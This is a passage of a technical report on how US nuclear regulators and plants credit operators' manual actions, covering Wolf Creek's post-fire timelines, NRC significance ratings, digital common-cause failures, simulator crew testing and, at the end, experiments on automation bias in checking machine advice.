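According to *Summary of Joint EPRI/NRC-RES Main Control Room Abandonment Research Project* (Lindeman, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), analysts can assume that the crew will leave if smoke, flames or toxic gas make the main control room uninhabitable. They need to estimate only the chance that the crew then fails to shut the plant down.

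Deciding to leave the control room is much harder if the room is comfortable but the controls have stopped working, as might happen after a fire in the cable spreading room. Some switches may fail while others still work, and the crew has to judge when it has lost too much control to stay. Lindeman and colleagues found that most plants' procedures gave no explicit criteria for this decision. They recommend treating failure to make it as a separate event with its own probability. Where the procedure is vague, the analyst should interview operators and trainers about which readings they would leave on, and their answers have to agree.

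In 2023, the second supplement to NUREG-1921 explained how to calculate the time available for this decision. NRC and EPRI start with the whole time window, then subtract the delay before the necessary cues appear and the time required for the first actions after leaving. If harm follows after 60 minutes, the cues are complete after 10, and the first actions take 30, the crew has 20 minutes to decide. This method gives all the spare time to the decision and none to the actions, so a crew that used its full 20 minutes would have no time to deal with a locked door.

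If the crew can feasibly decide within that time, the analyst uses a decision tree to estimate the probability that it fails to do so. The guidance team tried to use existing methods before designing new trees, and it obtained the probabilities from experts, who had little direct experience to draw on. According to Lindeman and colleagues, no US plant had abandoned its control room because of a fire by 2016, and crews very rarely practised abandonment realistically in a simulator. Some operators may also doubt that a fire would ever force them out, which could make them slower to accept that they have to leave.

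After the crew leaves, several people have to work at different places with fewer alarms, readings and telephones than they are used to. Analysts therefore need a timeline for each operator that shows where that operator has to wait for another. The 2023 supplement also covers failures of command and communication, including doing things in the wrong order. Even if every operator finishes on time, the shutdown could still fail if, for example, one starts a pump before another has opened the valve that supplies it with water.

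## What reviews, inspections and real fires have shown

Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant in Coffey County, Kansas, assigns one operator on every shift to work valves and breakers by hand if there is a fire outside the control room. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014) evaluates these actions in eight fire areas using NUREG-1852 and gives a timeline for each area.

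### From a violation to an evaluation

Wolf Creek received its licence in 1985, so Appendix R does not apply to it directly, but the plant's safety analysis report refers to the same requirements. That report also allowed a "diverse means" of shutting down. For years the licensee took this to cover any reasonable action, including operating valves and breakers by hand.

NRC inspectors disagreed in 2005, finding that Wolf Creek was using manual actions in place of the physical protection in III.G.2. They rated the violation Green, the lowest of the agency's four significance ratings. The plant denied the violation. The NRC maintained that the actions were not covered by the plant's licence, but agreed not to penalise the plant if it corrected the problem by 5 March 2009.

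The plant sensibly first tried to reduce the number of actions, since each one removed was one fewer that could fail. A closer study of whether fire could really cause each circuit fault did not eliminate any. Calculations of the reactor's behaviour eliminated some by showing that the reactor could stay safe without them. Engineers also rerouted cables, moved instruments, added barriers and created a new fire area. They used NUREG-1852 only for the remaining actions, where changing the plant would have cost too much or the operator seemed to have enough time.

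### How the plant counts the minutes

Wolf Creek starts timing when the fire starts and assumes that all spurious operations happen at that moment. NUREG-1852 starts timing later, when the fire is detected. The plant's approach therefore avoids one of the critics' complaints, that timelines leave out the time a fire burns unnoticed.

The engineers calculate how long a smoke detector would take to respond to a small fire, because a larger one would trigger it sooner. If the room has only one detector, they add 5 minutes for someone to confirm the fire. They then allow 7 minutes for the control room to diagnose the problem. The time for the action itself comes from walk-throughs in which several operators simulated it.

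Finally, they add a list of possible delays:

- 1 minute for each action, so the operator can repeat the instructions back;
- 3 minutes for electronic doors that have lost power and need a key;
- 2 minutes for signing in to the area with radiation controls, if the route passes through it;
- 3 minutes for differences between people, such as size, strength and speed of thought.

Wolf Creek calls an action feasible if at least one demonstration fits within the time available, and reliable if the action still fits with the delays added. The plant calls the time left after the delays the "time margin", which is narrower than the margin used so far because that one also has to cover the delays. Wolf Creek does not set a minimum margin, so an action with one minute left would pass.

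The staffing closely follows the NRC's criteria. The assigned operator has no duties in the control room, the fire brigade, security or emergency planning. The operator carries a radio, a flashlight, a master key and wire cutters. The radio may not work, because a short circuit anywhere in the antenna cable disables the whole system, so the operator goes to the control room for instructions in person. The timelines include any walks back there between actions.

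### Three fires at Wolf Creek

The table shows the plant's figures, in minutes, for three of the eight areas. The last row is the time available divided by the time required, excluding the delays.

| | Lower cable spreading room | Cable chase behind the control room | Auxiliary building corridor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detect and confirm the fire | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Diagnose the problem | 7 | 7 | 7 |
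| Perform the actions | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Time required before delays | 29 | 27 | 38 |
| Listed delays | 13 | 7 | 26 |
| Time required with delays | 42 | 34 | 64 |
| Time available | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| Time left | 8 | 26 | 136 |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The cable spreading room has the smallest margin. A fire there could prevent the control room from closing two "letdown" valves, which let water out of the reactor's cooling system. The cables for the two valves run in trays less than 12 inches apart. The same fire could open the spray valves that lower the pressure in the cooling system, and start a containment spray pump that drains a tank of reserve water.

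One operator has to deal with all of this. In the plant's timeline, the operator first puts on protective clothing and opens the breaker for the spray pump, which takes 6 minutes, then walks back to the control room in 3 minutes. The operator then fetches a ladder and closes an air valve about 10 feet above the floor in another building, which takes 9 minutes. This cuts off the compressed air that holds the letdown and pressure spray valves open, and they close within another 3 minutes.

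The last figure is some of the best evidence in the evaluation because it comes from a routine test in which the plant actually shuts off the air. Closing the air valve also affects dozens of other components, and the engineers checked that none of them would interfere with the shutdown.

A reviewer who insisted on a factor of 2 would want 58 minutes for this sequence and would reject it. The 8-minute margin also depends on some optimistic assumptions, and it would disappear if diagnosis took 15 minutes instead of 7. The plant based its 7-minute estimate on the layout of the fire procedure and on how control room crews performed in fire brigade drills. But this fire could affect several systems at once, and the crew would have to work out what was wrong from tank levels and pressures while dealing with the fire.

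The 3 minutes for differences between people may also be too short. In 2004, the NRC's panel added 5 to 13 minutes for these differences in a scenario that took 32 minutes. That scenario was different, but adding 13 minutes here would make the operator 2 minutes late.

However, the plant cautiously assumed that the operator would deal with the spray pump first, although the letdown valves are more urgent. By the plant's figures, an operator who started with the air valve would have the letdown valves closed after 33 minutes, with 17 to spare, and the breaker open after 41 minutes, within the 60 available for the pump. A procedure that put the air valve first could therefore double the smallest margin with almost no drawback. The plant leaves the order to the control room crew, who will act on whichever fault they diagnose first.

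The cable chase is a shaft for cables, 12 feet square and more than 25 feet high. Smoke takes an estimated 9 minutes to set off the detector, and confirming the fire takes another 5, so more than half of the 27 minutes pass before diagnosis begins. In a similar chase half as high, the detector responds within a minute. The operator's task, opening the breaker for a spray pump, takes 6 minutes in either case. Better fire detection in the tall chase would save more time than a faster operator could.

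The chase opens into the back of the control room, where the operator goes for instructions. Firefighters who open the door could let smoke in. Based on judgement rather than testing, the plant considers this acceptable because the chase is small and the fire brigade will take care.

The corridor fire could leave three steam relief valves stuck open or shut. The operator visits each valve separately, and walking back to the control room accounts for 15 of the 26 minutes of delays. The operator has plenty of time for this, and the plant's calculations show that the reactor could remain in a safe, hot condition even if nobody went to the valves.

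If a valve had stuck open, the steam enclosure where the operator works would be hot and humid. The plant relies on experience, since its operators have isolated open relief valves while working closer to the steam line than this action requires. Cables for two of the valves are also wrapped in Thermo-Lag, though the plant does not count it as a qualified barrier.

For each action, Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation gives a single time in whole minutes. It does not give the number of operators timed or how much their results varied, so nobody could estimate σ from the evaluation and turn the margins into failure probabilities. Timing "multiple operators" is still better than timing the one established crew that the NRC would accept.

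### What the NRC approved

Wolf Creek applied for approval on 4 March 2009, the day before its grace period ended. The NRC sent questions in January 2010, and the plant answered them in March (Garrett, 2010, *Changes to License Condition 2.C(5)*). The NRC approved the actions in December 2010 through Amendment 191 to the plant's licence.

The approval covered Revision 7 of the evaluation, but the figures above come from Revision 9. If Revision 7 gave the same times for the cable spreading room, as seems likely, the NRC accepted a ratio of 1.7. That would fit its statement in NUREG-1852 that it did not always expect a factor of 2.

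The plant can make some later changes without prior approval. It needs approval to add an action for equipment that it classes as required for the shutdown, or to reduce the margin of such an action by more than 10%. But it classes all the equipment in the eight areas as only "important to safe shutdown", meaning that the equipment could interfere with a shutdown but is not part of the train that the plant relies on. The distinction comes from SECY-08-0093, a 2008 NRC policy paper, under which manual actions for equipment "important to safe shutdown" do not need prior approval.

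As a result, the 10% limit does not protect the 8-minute margin. The plant could reduce the margin without asking the NRC, as long as its own analysis still showed that the action was feasible and reliable and its licence otherwise allowed the change. The reactor can shut down without letdown, but the valves still have to close within 50 minutes, whichever class they belong to, so the size of the margin seems as important here as it would be for required equipment.

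Peach Bottom, an older plant in Pennsylvania, needed an exemption instead. It applied on 6 March 2009, and NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* (2011) granted the exemption on 30 March 2011. The decision concerned manual actions in eleven fire areas, according to NRC's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC, Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (2011). Millstone 2 in Connecticut applied for a similar exemption in June 2011 and gave the NRC further information in February 2012.

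Approvals like these probably make manual actions as a group look better than they are. Wolf Creek removed some actions before it applied, and other licensees presumably leave out those they cannot defend. A licensee can also withdraw a request before the NRC decides, as Wolf Creek did with a different fire protection request (NRC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Application for Amendment to Facility Operating License*, 2011).

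### How much the rest of the fire protection counts

For each area, Wolf Creek also argues that a fire serious enough to require the action is unlikely. The cables in the spreading room meet a flame-resistance standard, and NRC inspection guidance assumes that such cables do not catch fire by themselves. The room has smoke detectors, and sprinklers cover most of it. The plant says the only notable ignition sources are two electric heaters near the ceiling.

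One heater is 6 inches from a stack of seven cable trays, three of which carry cables for the letdown and pressure spray valves. The plant argues that these three would escape a heater fire because they are below the heater and hot gases rise. The top two trays are higher but have steel covers. The other heater is in a corner without sprinklers, where staff may not leave combustible material unattended unless the plant's fire protection group has reviewed it.

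These are reasonable arguments for accepting the arrangement as a whole. But the steel covers and the rules about combustible material only make it less likely that an operator will need to close the air valve, and don't help the operator close it within the 50 minutes available.

### A change of lighting

The 2014 evaluation relied on fixed emergency lights along the operator's route and at the equipment. In August 2022 Wolf Creek asked to use lights mounted on hard hats instead. NRC's *Revisions to Safety Evaluation Related to Amendment 237* (2024) reports that the agency's staff asked how the operators would find their way with only these lights. The staff also noticed that the plant did not appear to have updated its feasibility and reliability review for the change.

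The NRC approved the lights in August 2023. The plant kept its fixed 8-hour lights in a few places, including the control room and the hard-hat rack. An NRC file list shows that a tenth revision of the evaluation existed by April 2024.

The staff were right to ask. If operators originally walked the route in normal light, their times may be too short for someone using a headlamp, particularly on stairs or while carrying a ladder. An extra minute or two would hardly affect the corridor actions, but it would use up part of the 8 minutes in the cable spreading room.

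The NRC's first safety evaluation wrongly stated that the fixed lights drew their power from vital electrical buses, with diesel generators as a backup. Wolf Creek pointed out that the lights used ordinary lighting circuits and batteries. The NRC corrected the text without changing its decision, because operators would finish all the actions long before the batteries ran out. But manual actions often depend on details like this, such as which power supply still works after a fire.

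### How the NRC rates an action that would fail

The 2005 violation at Wolf Creek was about missing approval. Inspectors can also find that an action would take too long or that something blocks the route. In either case the NRC rates the finding by how much it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core. NRC's *Technical Basis Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026), issued on 30 April and in effect since 18 May, gives these thresholds for each year that a reactor operates:

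| Colour | Increase in frequency of core damage | Increase in frequency of a large early release of radioactive material |
|---|---:|---:|
| Green | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 or more |

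The fire protection process normally assigns a colour based on the risk of core damage. If an analyst also calculates the risk of a release and gets a more severe colour, the more severe colour applies.

The process has three phases. In Phase 1 an analyst answers screening questions, which may show that the problem is minor or Green. In Phase 2 the analyst estimates how often a fire would start and the chances that it would be severe, that nobody would put it out in time, and that core damage would follow. Phase 3 is a detailed analysis, which the NRC recommends for any problem rated above Green in Phase 2.

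Phase 2 generally leaves out spurious operations and human error, which usually matter most for a manual action, since a spurious operation creates the need for the action and a human error can make it fail. The NRC considers them in Phase 3 if necessary, and analysts may go straight to Phase 3 when a finding is complex. They should probably do so for most doubtful manual actions, because otherwise they might rate a finding Green using a calculation that leaves out its main cause.

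In an example with invented numbers, a fire bad enough to require a manual action occurs once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, and operators would normally fail 5% of the time. An inspector then finds that a locked gate would have stopped them every time. If each failure led to core damage, the gate would raise the core damage frequency by 0.95 per 100,000 years, and the finding would be White. If other equipment would prevent core damage nine times out of ten, the finding would be Green. A gate locked for only one month of the year would also produce a Green finding, even without the other equipment, because the NRC averages the increase over a year.

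In all three cases, the operator could not have reached the valve. A Green rating therefore does not show that an action would have worked, since it may mean only that the fire is rare or that the plant has another way to cool the reactor. Rating findings this way makes sense for deciding which problems need the NRC's attention first, but a count of Green findings is weak evidence of how reliable manual actions are.

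The ratings are also approximate. The NRC describes the simplified method as slightly conservative and aims for accuracy within a factor of ten, which is the width of the White band and of the Yellow band. The NRC normally analyses findings one at a time and combines them only if they have a common cause. A late manual action and an unrelated broken sprinkler could each be rated Green, although a fire would be much harder for the operator to handle with both.

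### The Robinson fires

On 28 March 2010 the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina had two electrical fires in one evening. The first began when a high-voltage cable failed. A breaker that should have isolated the fault did not open, and the reactor shut down automatically.

The NRC's inspectors found that the crew then misread the plant's condition. The crew was slow to notice that a valve had closed and cut off one source of cooling for the reactor coolant pump seals, which keep water from leaking out of the cooling system. The other source was also at risk, because its pumps were drawing from a tank that was running low and their supply had not switched automatically to a larger tank. About four hours after the first fire, operators reset an electrical relay before isolating the damaged equipment. This sent power back into the fault and started the second fire.

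A time margin would have helped with only part of this. If operators eventually notice a closed valve, extra time may let them reopen it before the seals fail. But the usual timeline assumes that diagnosis starts promptly and takes a few minutes, as at Wolf Creek. The crew at Robinson overlooked the valve for longer than that. More time would not have prevented the second fire, because the operators took the wrong action rather than acting too late.

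The fire at Robinson shows that a crew can fail to recognise a problem when the control room is still usable and most of the equipment still works. It did not test a credited manual action, because the important mistakes happened in the control room.

### Why the record is so thin

Fires severe enough to require credited manual actions are rare, so there are hardly any real attempts to study. If each reactor had one such fire every 100,000 years, a rate made up for illustration, the roughly 90 reactors in the United States would together have one about every 1,100 years. Even if the true rate were much higher, there could still be too few fires to measure how often operators succeed.

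Demonstrations are more common, but it takes many of them to establish a low failure rate. If five crews out of five succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that crews fail less than 1% of the time, a plant would need 299 successes in a row.

A plant could in principle collect 299 runs over the years by recording every training run. But the runs would have to be independent and resemble a real fire, and Wolf Creek's operators only simulated the actions. Simulated runs like these would give a good estimate of how long it takes to fetch the ladder, but they would add little evidence about whether a crew in a real fire would send someone to get it.

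## Operator actions credited outside fire protection

Plants also rely on operators in emergencies other than fires, such as a burst pipe or a failure of the software that should shut the reactor down. As with fires, the licensee must show that operators can act in time to prevent harm. But most of these actions happen in the control room, so a plant can time every crew on a simulator, which it can't easily do when someone has to reach a valve at the end of a smoky corridor.

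### Minimum times in place of measured ones

In some older plants, operators had to act soon after a pipe break. Emergency pumps first drew water from a tank, and operators had to switch the pumps to another supply before the tank ran out. The time available depended on the size of the break. The NRC took up the problem in 1978, according to its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*. The agency wanted a time criterion for such actions, including a way to decide when a plant had to automate them.

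The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), requires designers to work out the minimum time that must pass before the safety analysis may assume that operators have acted. If harm would occur before then, the designer must automate the action or redesign the system.

Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum for some action is 15 minutes. If harm follows after 12 minutes, the plant needs an automatic system, even if crews could do the job in 4. If harm follows after 20 minutes, the designer can plan to rely on operators without timing anyone. A fixed minimum is convenient early in a design, when there is no control room to test. The conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* says that the 1984 edition provided simple rules for preliminary design, with times that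 already included conservative margins.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) covered accidents that make the reactor shut down automatically. It set separate time intervals for diagnosing the problem and carrying out the action, and allowed exceptions based on performance data.

In 1995 NRC staff proposed to settle the 1978 issue by endorsing this edition. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against it because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The objection was serious because nobody outside the standard's working group could tell how much of each interval was based on measured performance and how much was added as caution. The staff agreed to consider alternatives. They did not expect new rules to improve safety substantially or to be worth their cost, and in 2000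 the committee supported closing the issue without them.

The NRC's fire panel also found the 1994 edition too broad, and probably too conservative, for setting margins on fire actions. Its use of general intervals for classes of accidents helps to explain why. A fire may close a valve without shutting down the reactor, and the time needed to reopen that valve depends on the route, the smoke and the handwheel, which a general interval cannot reflect. A licensee that added a fire margin to a time that already included a margin would also be double-counting.

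The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), has a different purpose. It gives criteria and methods for identifying time-limited actions, calculating and validating their times, and tracking and documenting them. It covers any such action that the plant's accident analysis or licensing basis relies on, and is no longer limited to accidents with an automatic shutdown. The society reaffirmed it on 4 October 2024. A plant that follows it has to manage its own list of times and keep them valid, much as the NRC now asks plants to do for actions that back up digital systems.

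### When an operator replaces an automatic system

ANSI/ANS-58.8 began as a tool for designers, but licensees also change plants that are already running. In October 1997 the NRC issued Information Notice 97-78, *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions*, to alert them to a recent increase in changes that replaced automatic systems with operators or altered the response times that plants assumed.

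Both kinds of change can weaken a plant without altering much equipment. An automatic valve closes when a sensor reading reaches a set limit, but an operator who takes over the job has to notice the reading, interpret it, find the procedure and turn the right switch, possibly while dealing with several other alarms. Changing a response time can be even less visible. If a safety analysis assumes that operators will isolate a leak within 10 minutes and the licensee changes this to 15, the control room looks the same, but the plant has to withstand five more minutes of leakage.

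The NRC could not review every such change in equal depth. In *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions*, Higgins and O'Hara (2000) suggested using risk to decide which changes deserved the most attention. The final version is NUREG-1764, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007). The reviewer first estimates how much the change affects the plant's risk. The greater the effect, the more closely the reviewer examines human factors, meaning how well the task, equipment, procedures and training suit the people doing the job.

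For example, suppose that a plant needs a certain valve to close once in 10,000 years of operation, and that core damage follows if it stays open. An automatic system fails once in 1,000 attempts, and an operator fails 20 times in 1,000. Replacing the system with the operator raises the frequency of core damage by 1.9 per million years. The increase is above one per million years, the level below which the NRC treats a digital failure as not risk significant. If the plant needed the valve only once in 100,000 years, the increase would be 0.19 per million years, and a lighter review would be reasonable. The frequencies and failure rates in this example are invented.

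The weak point is the estimate of the operator's failure rate, because a human factors review is supposed to find out whether the operator is likely to succeed. A licensee that underestimates this rate could get a lighter review. The reviewer can guard against this by first assuming that the operator always fails. If the increase in risk is still small, the estimate hardly matters.

On 25 August 2026, the NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* page still listed the 2007 revision as the latest. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) cites it as NRC guidance on important human actions.

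### A fault in every copy of the software

The NRC's most detailed method for crediting operators outside fire protection concerns digital protection systems. These systems monitor the reactor, shut it down when a reading passes a limit and start emergency cooling. A plant has several redundant channels, but if they all run the same software, they may all contain the same mistake. An unusual combination of readings could then trigger the mistake in every channel at once, which the NRC calls a common-cause failure.

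When two trains run identical programs, a mistake in the program can disable both, much as the fire at Browns Ferry reached the cables of both trains. Engineers can separate cables with distance and a barrier, but putting the programs in different rooms does not remove the mistake they share.

Testing rarely rules out such a mistake. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, 2024), a licensee that relies on testing alone has to test every combination of inputs, in every possible sequence, and every path through the program. A system with 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations. At a million tests a second, testing each combination once would take 13 days, and testing every sequence of two combinations would take 38 billion years.

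The licensee can use different designs in different channels, so that one mistake does not affect them all. It can also add a different automatic system as a backup, or show that the plant would stay within acceptable limits even if the software failed. The NRC's commissioners broadened a 1993 policy in 2023, and the licensee may now instead show that the failure is not significant to risk. It can also rely on operators to start the safety equipment by hand. The NRC accepts this if they can act in time, the action is feasible and reliable, and the equipment they use is unlikely to fail from the same cause.

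The NRC considers these failures less likely than the accidents plants must normally be designed for, so a licensee may calculate the consequences with realistic assumptions. The limits are also looser than in the usual safety analysis. For example, in a serious accident combined with a software failure, the plant must keep radiation releases within the dose guidelines and prevent any breach of the cooling system or containment beyond those caused by the accident itself.

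Realistic assumptions usually increase the calculated time available to operators. But they also remove the reserve hidden in conservative assumptions, which the industry had cited in the dispute over fire margins, so the licensee can't count on that reserve if a crew is slow.

### Displays and controls that do not share the fault

Operators can take over from failed software only if they can see that something is wrong. Suppose that one computer system processes the pressure reading, starts the emergency pumps when needed and displays the pressure on the operators' screen. If a fault freezes the reading at its normal value, the pumps do not start, and the operators see a normal pressure and have no reason to start them. Having an hour instead of 10 minutes would not help, because the cue never appears. A person checking a machine's advice would be in the same position if all the evidence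 came from that machine.

The controls can fail in the same way if pressing "start" on a screen sends the command through the faulty software. The NRC therefore advises connecting the manual controls downstream of any equipment the failure could affect, so that the command reaches the pump without passing through that equipment.

Even if the licensee addresses the software failure in another way, the NRC's policy normally requires independent displays and controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions. In existing US reactors, these functions include stopping the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough water in the cooling system and keeping the containment sealed. A second computer system could provide the displays and controls if its software and design are different enough, because they do not have to be hardwired. A licensee may also propose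 another arrangement if the plant would be equally safe.

However, operators may be unfamiliar with backup controls. *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), chapter 18 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan for licence applications, points out that operators use a plant's ordinary control system during an emergency if it is available. If the safety controls have a different design, operators may make more mistakes on them, since they use them less often. The two systems should therefore differ internally to avoid a shared fault but look alike to operators. Designers can probably achieve both to some extent, for example by using the same labels and layout on different hardware.

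A software fault can also disable the control room's alarms while the protection system keeps working. To judge how much this matters, an analyst may assume that the operators fail every time. The analyst can use a lower failure probability if other indicators would still alert the operators, but has to justify it.

### Estimating the time and choosing a margin

Once a licensee has shown that the crew will have working displays and controls, it must show that the crew can use them in time. Attachment A to chapter 18 describes the method. The NRC first issued it in 2014 as a separate appendix about digital failures, then rewrote it in 2016 to cover credited operator actions in general. The current versions appear to be Revision 3 of chapter 18 (December 2016) and Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 (May 2024).

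The licensee gets the time available for an action from the analysis of how the plant responds. To find the time required, it lists the steps, including acknowledging the alarm, choosing a procedure, diagnosing the problem and operating the controls, and estimates how long each takes. The estimates can come from interviews, past events, computer models, mock-ups or a panel of experts. The NRC also accepts the way ANSI/ANS-58.8 divides up a task, but warns that the standard's times may be wrong for digital systems because those times were validated on analog controls. An operator using a digital system may have to navigate through screens to find a pump, while an analog switch is always in the same place.

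The licensee may count only the equipment that would still work during the failure. It may count only the minimum crew unless it allows time to call in more people. It must then justify a margin. One acceptable choice is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible mistake.

Suppose that operators need 10 minutes to diagnose a software failure and start the emergency pumps. If they choose the wrong procedure, they lose 6 minutes before they realise it and go back. If they press the wrong switch, they lose 2 minutes. The margin is then 6 minutes, so the plant needs more than 16 minutes available. A factor of 2 would require 20 minutes. For a 40-minute task with the same possible mistakes, the plant would need just over 46 minutes with the margin, compared with 80 minutes with the factor of 2.

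This margin is easier to defend than a percentage because it has a specific purpose. However, it allows for only one mistake, and a crew that chooses the wrong procedure under stress may also press the wrong switch. The method also depends on the analyst identifying the mistake that would cause the longest delay. In this example, if the analyst doesn't consider that the crew might choose the wrong procedure, the margin shrinks from 6 minutes to 2.

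The NRC looks more closely at complex situations and at actions with less than 30 minutes between the time required and the time available. It doesn't exempt actions with longer margins, because it found conditions too varied for a general cut-off.

For complex changes and new designs, the NRC recommends a preliminary check before the full simulator test. People who did not make the estimate should do this check, since they are more likely to notice an unwritten assumption. If the margin is under 30 minutes, they should use at least two methods, such as a walk-through and a partial simulator. A problem found at this stage is much cheaper to fix than one found when the control room is nearly finished.

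### Testing the crews

The main test takes place on a simulator that reproduces the plant's own control room in real time. The NRC expects all the plant's crews to take part and sets two conditions:

1. The crews' average time must be no longer than the estimated time required.
2. Each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available.

In the pump example, suppose 20 minutes are available and five crews take 8, 9, 9, 10 and 13 minutes. The average is 9.8 minutes, just under the estimate of 10. The slowest crew's time plus the 6-minute margin is 19 minutes, so the action passes. If the times were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 15 minutes, the average would be the same, but the slowest crew's time plus the margin would be 21 minutes. The action would then fail, even though every crew finished within 20 minutes.

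The second condition makes this test stricter than a demonstration by one crew. A good average time isn't enough, because even the slowest crew must have time to correct a mistake. The first condition also shows when estimates were too optimistic.

Timing several crews also shows how much they differ. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, the first five crews give a σ of about 0.18. If the estimated average and spread were exact, only about one crew in 27,000 would need more than 20 minutes. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating both from five crews raises the figure to about one in 90. One crew could not support a rate nearly that low, but five are still too few to establish a very low failure rate. The calculation covers only slowness in the simulated event and is not part of the NRC's method.

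For an action outside the control room, the people who would normally do it have to perform it on the real equipment or an accurate mock-up. The test has to account for travel, communication, lighting, security doors and harsh conditions. A new type of reactor has no licensed crews yet, so the applicant agrees with the NRC on a minimum number of crews and can use people who have operated a similar reactor.

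If the crews fail, the licensee has to change the design or the operating strategy, repeat the analysis and test again. If no version works, it should consider automating the action.

In a separate attachment on minimum staffing, the NRC warns that a heavily loaded crew can perform every task correctly and still be "fragile", with little capacity to handle another problem. Two crews that both finish in 10 minutes may therefore differ in reliability if one was close to its limit.

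### Keeping the result valid

Changes to a plant's equipment, procedures or training can make a successful test out of date, so the licensee needs a plan for checking that operators can still perform the action. The licensee doesn't have to repeat the full simulator test and can collect the evidence through its normal training programme. It keeps the results on site for NRC inspectors.

The NRC also asks licensees to protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and to teach design engineers which equipment operators depend on. Otherwise, an engineer might move a control to another screen without knowing that a safety analysis allows the crew only a minute to find it. Wolf Creek's change to hard-hat lamps raised a similar question about operator actions during fires.

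### Differences between the three methods

The table compares the fire guide with the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the fire panel considered, and with the NRC's method in chapter 18.

| | Fire guide (NUREG-1852) | ANSI/ANS-58.8 (1994) | Chapter 18, Attachment A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the time required | A timed demonstration | Set minimum intervals | Estimates for each step, then simulator times |
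| Form of the margin | Extra time that the licensee justifies for each action | Caution already included in the intervals | Extra time that the licensee justifies, such as the longest recovery from one mistake |
| Crews tested | One established crew | None when using the set intervals | All crews, or an agreed minimum for a new design |
| Missed diagnosis | Reliable readings, training and time to correct mistakes | A set interval for diagnosis | Crews diagnose a simulated event, with time to recover from one mistake |

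The simulator test is the only one of the three in which the crew can fail to diagnose the event, provided nobody tells them about it beforehand. A crew that never recognises the failure does not finish, so the action does not pass.

But a test with only a few crews can easily miss a problem of this kind. In the training scenario that Chang described, one crew in 14 overlooked a clear alarm. If that were the true rate, there would be a 69% chance that all five crews at a five-crew plant would notice the alarm. The plant could then pass the test even though one crew in 14 would fail during a real event, and the recorded times would not reveal this.

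Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, but on an ordinary shift, a digital protection system may have worked without trouble for years. The NRC warns that operators in highly automated plants can have too little to do, because they mainly monitor the automation, and that they can act late or miss a task through inattention.

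## How well people catch errors in machine advice

To test whether people notice mistakes in a machine's advice, researchers plant wrong recommendations and count how many people reject them. Timing people does not measure this. The results matter for any human check, meaning a person's review of a machine's recommendation before it takes effect.

### Automation bias and complacency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Stein (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on AI in nuclear safety reviews. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it.

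Complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a machine that usually works. An operator might compare the first fifty recommendations with the gauges, find them all correct, and stop checking. Stein points out that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually wasted effort.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to Stein, pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not do so. In 2003, crews operating Patriot missiles in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this partly to training that put too little emphasis on independent verification. These older cases show that trained professionals can follow a machine when it is wrong,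 but not how often they would do so with today's systems.

### Ticks and crosses in a nuclear simulator

The closest nuclear experiment used a computerised procedure, which displays the steps on a screen and compares plant readings with the required values. If a step requires a tank's level to be above a certain value, the software shows a green tick when it is and a red X when it isn't. Researchers from the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme based in Norway, worked with the NRC at its training centre in Chattanooga to see what operators would do when the software got this wrong.

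*Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) reports that the participants, who were not licensed operators, noticed when a red X should have been a tick but missed ticks that should have been Xs. The study's own report, quoted in *What We Have Learned so Far About the Importance of MTO* (Bye, 2017), suggests that the symbols themselves may cause a bias, since both carry the same amount of information. A simpler explanation is that an X interrupts the work and gives the operator a reason to look at the gauge, while a tick lets the operator move on. Missing a false tick is probably more dangerous, because a crew that wrongly believes the tank is full will carry on.

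In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, by contrast, the false ticks did not mislead the crew, because it checked everything. Bye notes that the plant's control room rules call for this checking and that crews train in it. The original study was short and had few participants, and Bye gives no detection rates for either study, so the comparison shows only that working habits can make a large difference. He also asks how checking everything affects a crew's workload, and cites Korean research in which the confirmation tasks in computerised procedures gave the shift supervisor more work.

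### Experiments that counted the errors

More precise figures come from outside nuclear power. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images of mixed dark and light cells. A simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations for one of the six mixtures, the one with 60% dark cells. People working without advice misclassified 4% of these images, but people who saw the wrong recommendation misclassified 35%.

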